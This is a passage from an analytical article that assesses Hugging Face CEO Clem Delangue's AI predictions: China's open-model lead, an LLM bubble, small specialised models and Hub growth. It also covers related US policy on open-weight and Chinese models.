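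Hugging Face was one of 25 organisations that signed Nvidia's open letter in reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The letter lists only organisations, so Delangue's name isn't on it, but he cited it approvingly on CBS. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but still asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

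Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories. The letter never mentions China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted, so a company could sign it and still want Chinese models banned. Days earlier, Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) had listed OpenAI among the labs lobbying for limits, although its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune on 23 July that he didn't support a ban.

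By mid-October there was no general ban, and the government had not put Chinese model makers on its export blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes two narrower proposals, neither of which had become law:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others.

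The Senate text also covers models derived from these by fine-tuning, compression or merging, which bears directly on Delangue's reply about the American version. If the bill passes as Zhou describes it, the Pentagon probably couldn't use Cursor's Composer 2 or the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the breach. This blanket rule is crude, since it treats a heavily retrained model much like a compressed copy, but it accounts for the fact that changing who hosts a model doesn't change what is in it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November the administration took a different approach, restricting remote access to advanced US chips. That rule limits the computing power Chinese labs can rent and doesn't apply to their published models.

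Delangue's preferred answer to reliance on Chinese models is more American open models. He told Turing Post that if the US slowed open source down, it would lose its lead in AI within months or years, and only a few big companies could then compete. This is his most persuasive position on China, because it would reduce that reliance without taking anything away from defenders. The supply is growing. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer, and in October the US start-up Reflection AI released its first, Beam, with 501 billion parameters. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and is buying Hugging Face, so Delangue is now partly calling for his future owner's products when he asks for more American open models.

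## His yearly predictions and how they turned out

Delangue published six predictions about AI for 2024 and six more for 2025, each a line long and without a probability. He also posted the 2025 list on the Hub, under the user name clem (2024), on 2 December 2024. Below it, he marked his 2024 predictions with green ticks for hits and red dots for misses.

He seems to have stopped after the 2025 list. No list for 2026 or 2027 appears in press coverage of him, though one could be among his thousands of posts. The coverage also doesn't include any score he gave his 2025 predictions.

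### The marks he gave himself for 2024

Delangue gave himself a full tick for three of the six:

- A hyped AI company would go bankrupt or sell for a ridiculously low price. He named Inflection and Adept.
- Open-source language models would match the best closed ones.
- A popular medium would be mostly AI-generated. He cited NotebookLM, a Google app that turns documents into podcast-style conversations.

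He marked two others as partly correct. He ticked breakthroughs in video but not in time-series forecasting, biology or chemistry, and more talk about AI's monetary cost but not its environmental cost. The sixth prediction was that Hugging Face would reach 10 million "AI builders" without unemployment rising. He marked it as on its way, at 7 million.

The full ticks are generous. Microsoft and Amazon hired the founders of Inflection and Adept and licensed their technology, but neither start-up went bankrupt or was bought outright. For the open-source claim, he cited QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba had released a few days earlier. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary of the year's research and business news, says that Claude, Gemini and Llama had largely closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4o before its successor, o1, set a higher standard. Of those three, only Llama is open-weight, so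 open models had roughly caught up with the previous best model. OpenAI released the full version of o1 three days after Delangue's post.

His red dot for biology and chemistry is, if anything, too harsh. Two months earlier, two Google DeepMind researchers had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The main advance dated from 2020, though, so he could defend the mark. He marked himself down in public, which many forecasters avoid, but his marks don't seem to follow a consistent standard.

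### The six predictions for 2025

Delangue didn't say what would count as a hit, so the thresholds in the second column are one reasonable reading of his words.

| Prediction | What would count | By the end of 2025 | Since then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first major public protest related to AI | A march of several thousand people, mainly about AI | Hunger strikes and small rallies outside AI labs | Data centres became an issue in the 2026 US elections | Wrong |
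| A big company's market value halves, or worse, because of AI | A 50% fall that investors blame mainly on AI | WPP lost more than half its value and Gartner about half, with AI one cause among several | Software shares fell sharply in early 2026 over fears about AI agents | Too vague |
| At least 100,000 personal AI robots pre-ordered | Orders for home and hobby robots, leaving out vacuum cleaners | No sign of orders on that scale | Hugging Face had shipped nearly 10,000 of its Reachy Mini by May 2026 | Wrong, probably |
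| China starts to lead the AI race, as a consequence of leading in open source | The most capable model is Chinese | China led in open models, the US at the frontier | The same | Wrong as written |
| Big breakthroughs in AI for biology and chemistry | A result that changes what laboratories or doctors do | New models of the genome and a promising small drug trial | AI companies' science teams still focus largely on searching the literature | Too vague |
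| AI's economic and employment potential begins to show, with 15 million AI builders on Hugging Face | 15 million users | 13 million | 15 million by June 2026 | Wrong |

The protest prediction is hard to score because it called for the "first" major protest, and that had arguably already happened in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors struck for months, partly over AI. The public anger he foresaw did appear later, in elections. The yearly State of AI Report found that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in 2026 and that critics won primaries. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count showing that US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. However, these votes were not a protest, and they came a year too late to fulfil his prediction.

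Whether Delangue's market-value prediction came true depends on whether WPP and Gartner lost value "because of AI". WPP, the British advertising group, was losing clients while investors worried that AI would make advertisements cheap to produce. Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, faced cuts in US government contracts as well as fears that chatbots would replace its reports. Since both companies had other problems, the prediction can be judged either way. Nvidia had the most dramatic AI-related fall of the year, losing nearly $600 billion in a day in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1. That fall doesn't support the prediction, because it was only 17% of Nvidia's value and the shares recovered.

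Delangue had some power to make his robot forecast come true. Hugging Face bought the robot maker Pollen Robotics in 2025 and began selling Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, that summer. In the May 2026 interview *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble*, he said nearly 10,000 had shipped. That was about a tenth of his target, more than four months after the deadline. The forecast probably failed, although other makers could in principle account for the missing 90,000, since few of them publish order counts.

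Delangue marked his biology prediction for 2024 as a miss, even though that year had AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published encouraging results from a 71-patient trial of a lung drug found with AI, and DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It's hard to see how 2025 could count as a success by the standard he applied to 2024.

The sixth prediction pairs a number with a claim about AI's "potential" that nobody could refute, because that potential can begin to show in any year. Hugging Face reported 13 million users for 2025, two million short of his 15 million target. He had forecast 10 million for 2024, which the company reached by June 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). He was citing 15 million in June 2026. Hugging Face therefore reached both targets about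 half a year late, which is a fairly small error for a growth forecast. Calling every registered user an "AI builder" is a bigger problem, since plenty of people open an account just to download something.

None of the six predictions came true as written, though a generous judge could accept the three about WPP, the genome models and China's lead in open models.

### China's lead, by two measures

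Delangue's prediction about open models was right, and he made it seven weeks before R1 came out. China passed the US in cumulative downloads within eight months, and by the autumn of 2025 Qwen was the base for 40% of new fine-tuned models on the Hub, according to the investor Nathan Benaich, whom *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes.

He was wrong about the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale, ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first at the turn of the year, with a score of 154. Chinese labs also trailed on other indexes. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* assessed someone else's forecast that a model as capable as OpenAI's o3 would fit on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. It rated the forecast "False, but close" because DeepSeek's V3.1 scored below o3, which OpenAI had released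 in April.

Delangue predicted that China would start to lead "the AI race" because of its lead in open source. China did lead in open source, but it didn't start to lead the race, so the prediction is marked wrong as written in the table. Someone who defines the race by which models the world builds on would mark it right. That definition is defensible and probably close to Delangue's own, but it makes the prediction circular, because leading the race would then mean leading in open source.

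He renewed the claim on CNBC on 3 August 2026, saying of Chinese developers that "I wouldn't be surprised if they start dominating at the frontier" by the end of 2026 or in 2027 "at the rate of progress". Quartz (2026) quoted him in full but opened by saying that China could overtake American labs before the end of the year, leaving out 2027. The Chinese site 快科技 dropped his hedge as well, with a headline saying that Chinese AI would surpass America's by the end of the year.

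The first of his two dates has almost passed. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. All three models are American and closed. A Chinese model came closest to leading in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development leaderboard. State of AI Report calls this a lead on one major task leaderboard, not overall supremacy.

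"At the rate of progress" is the weak part of his reasoning. A lab that is behind overtakes only if it improves faster than the leader, and the leaders sped up. When Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index, the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, but it rose 20 between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated in the same way, but much more precisely. For each date, it measured how much earlier a closed model had first matched the best open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. The delay had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight models were still some months behind on that day, so the prediction was wrong, but its exact date let anyone check it.

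Delangue's second deadline is the end of 2027, and Kimi K3 shows that it is plausible. But a Chinese model that led the index for a month before an American one passed it wouldn't count as "dominating".

### The bubble that might burst in 2026

On 18 November 2025, Delangue told an Axios event in New York that large language models (LLMs, the kind behind ChatGPT) were in a bubble, but AI in general wasn't. "I think the LLM bubble might be bursting next year," he said, as quoted in AI News' *Hugging Face CEO says we’re in an ‘LLM bubble,’ not an AI bubble* (2025). He complained that all the money was going into the idea that one model, trained with enough computing power, would solve every problem for everyone.

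He didn't say what a burst would look like. A fair definition is that the companies selling LLMs, or those supplying their chips and data centres, lose about half their value and don't soon recover, or that investors stop funding them.

Nothing like that had happened by early December 2026. Nvidia's quarterly sales had doubled to $96.2 billion by August, according to The Information's *Inside Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Buy* (2026). They reached $115.8 billion the next quarter, with about 93% coming from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30.5 billion in December 2025, and less than a year later OpenAI alone had about $50 billion.

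Valuations are slower to reflect a crash, because a private company gets a new one only when somebody buys its shares. In early 2026 investors valued OpenAI at roughly $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, both far above their valuations the previous autumn. Nvidia agreed to pay nearly three times the 2023 valuation of Delangue's own company, Hugging Face, which also suggests that the market had not crashed.

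So the forecast is wrong for 2026, barring a collapse in the last weeks of December, though he said only that it "might" happen. There could still be a bubble, since one can last for years before it bursts. By May 2026 he had narrowed the claim to LLMs that companies sell through APIs, where he saw heavy spending on data centres and "uncertain margins", and he had begun saying "if there's a bubble". OpenAI's accounts give him some support. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent more than two dollars for each one it earned. According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal's figure of $50 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue had also barely changed in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

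### Smaller, specialised models

At the same event Delangue predicted "a multiplicity of models" customised for different problems. He said a bank's customer chatbot doesn't need to discuss the meaning of life, so the bank can use a smaller, cheaper and faster model, perhaps running on its own computers. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast* reports that he had earlier taken the Hub's growth past one million public models as a sign that specialised models often beat a single general one.

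The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the company's summer report, counts 151,448 models built on Qwen alone. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face announced the report on X, saying that small models "still dominate real-world usage", according to traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026).

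That line overstates what the data shows. The report warns that activity on the Hub leaves out API use, which is how most people use large models. The data is also weak evidence of a shift. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, before Delangue made his forecast, and none date from 2026. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but it turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, which is useful but can't replace a chatbot. Most of the variety on the Hub also goes largely unused, since 85.6% of its models have had fewer than 200 downloads ever.

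The evidence on model sizes is also mixed. In Hugging Face's spring report, the median size of downloaded models rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion. Typical users stayed with small models while a minority moved to much bigger ones. Some of the most admired open labs, including Moonshot and Z.ai, now publish almost no models below 70 billion parameters.

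Delangue expects routers to change this by picking a model for each request. In an X post collected in traeai's *什么是 Clement Delangue*, he predicted that automatic routing would move both usage and profits from frontier models to smaller, cheaper and more open ones. The mechanism makes sense, because people choosing for themselves tend to pick the most famous model even for trivial work. But a closed lab can route requests among its own small models and keep the money. Small models do handle a lot of work, as he predicted, but so far they haven't drawn the attention and money he expected.

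### What a list without probabilities can show

Delangue's August remark about China, "I wouldn't be surprised", gave no probability and could fit either a 20% or an 80% chance of Chinese dominance by the end of 2026. Those forecasts would get very different Brier scores, a measure forecasters often use. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If Chinese dominance doesn't happen by then, the 20% forecast would score 0.04 and be a sensible warning, while the 80% forecast would score 0.64 and be a bad mistake.

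Vox's Future Perfect team does attach probabilities to its predictions. Its review, *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025), counted a forecast as correct if it gave the event more than 50% and the event happened, or less than 50% and it didn't. This method gives 51% and 99% forecasts the same mark, but readers can use the published probabilities to calculate a more precise score.

Loose wording is a bigger problem when forecasters grade their own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He may be right, but his summary of the year includes the judgement that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", which an enthusiast for agents would have marked differently. Delangue's ticks for Inflection and NotebookLM have the same weakness.

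Six predictions a year are also too few to separate skill from luck. Someone who tossed a coin to answer six even-odds questions would get at least four right about a third of the time. The odds on Delangue's predictions were far from even, since 100,000 robot orders was very unlikely and some breakthrough in biology was almost certain.

The direction of his errors is more informative than their number. He expected the robots, the 15 million builders, China at the frontier and the bursting bubble too soon, and all four would have helped Hugging Face or vindicated its approach. This looks like an advocate's optimism about timing. It casts much less doubt on his sense of where AI was heading, which on Chinese open models was better than that of most people in the American industry.

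On 6 July 2026, Delangue suggested in *From a few hundred thousand to 100M AI builders in 2028* that Hugging Face's 15 million builders might become 100 million in 2028. This figure will be easier to check than his previous one. To reach it even by the end of 2028, the count would have to more than double each year, but it grew by about half in the year to June 2026. He also told Turing Post in May that AI agents might outnumber the Hub's human users by the end of 2026. If Hugging Face starts counting agents as builders, the total could reach 100 million even if the number of human builders doesn't grow.
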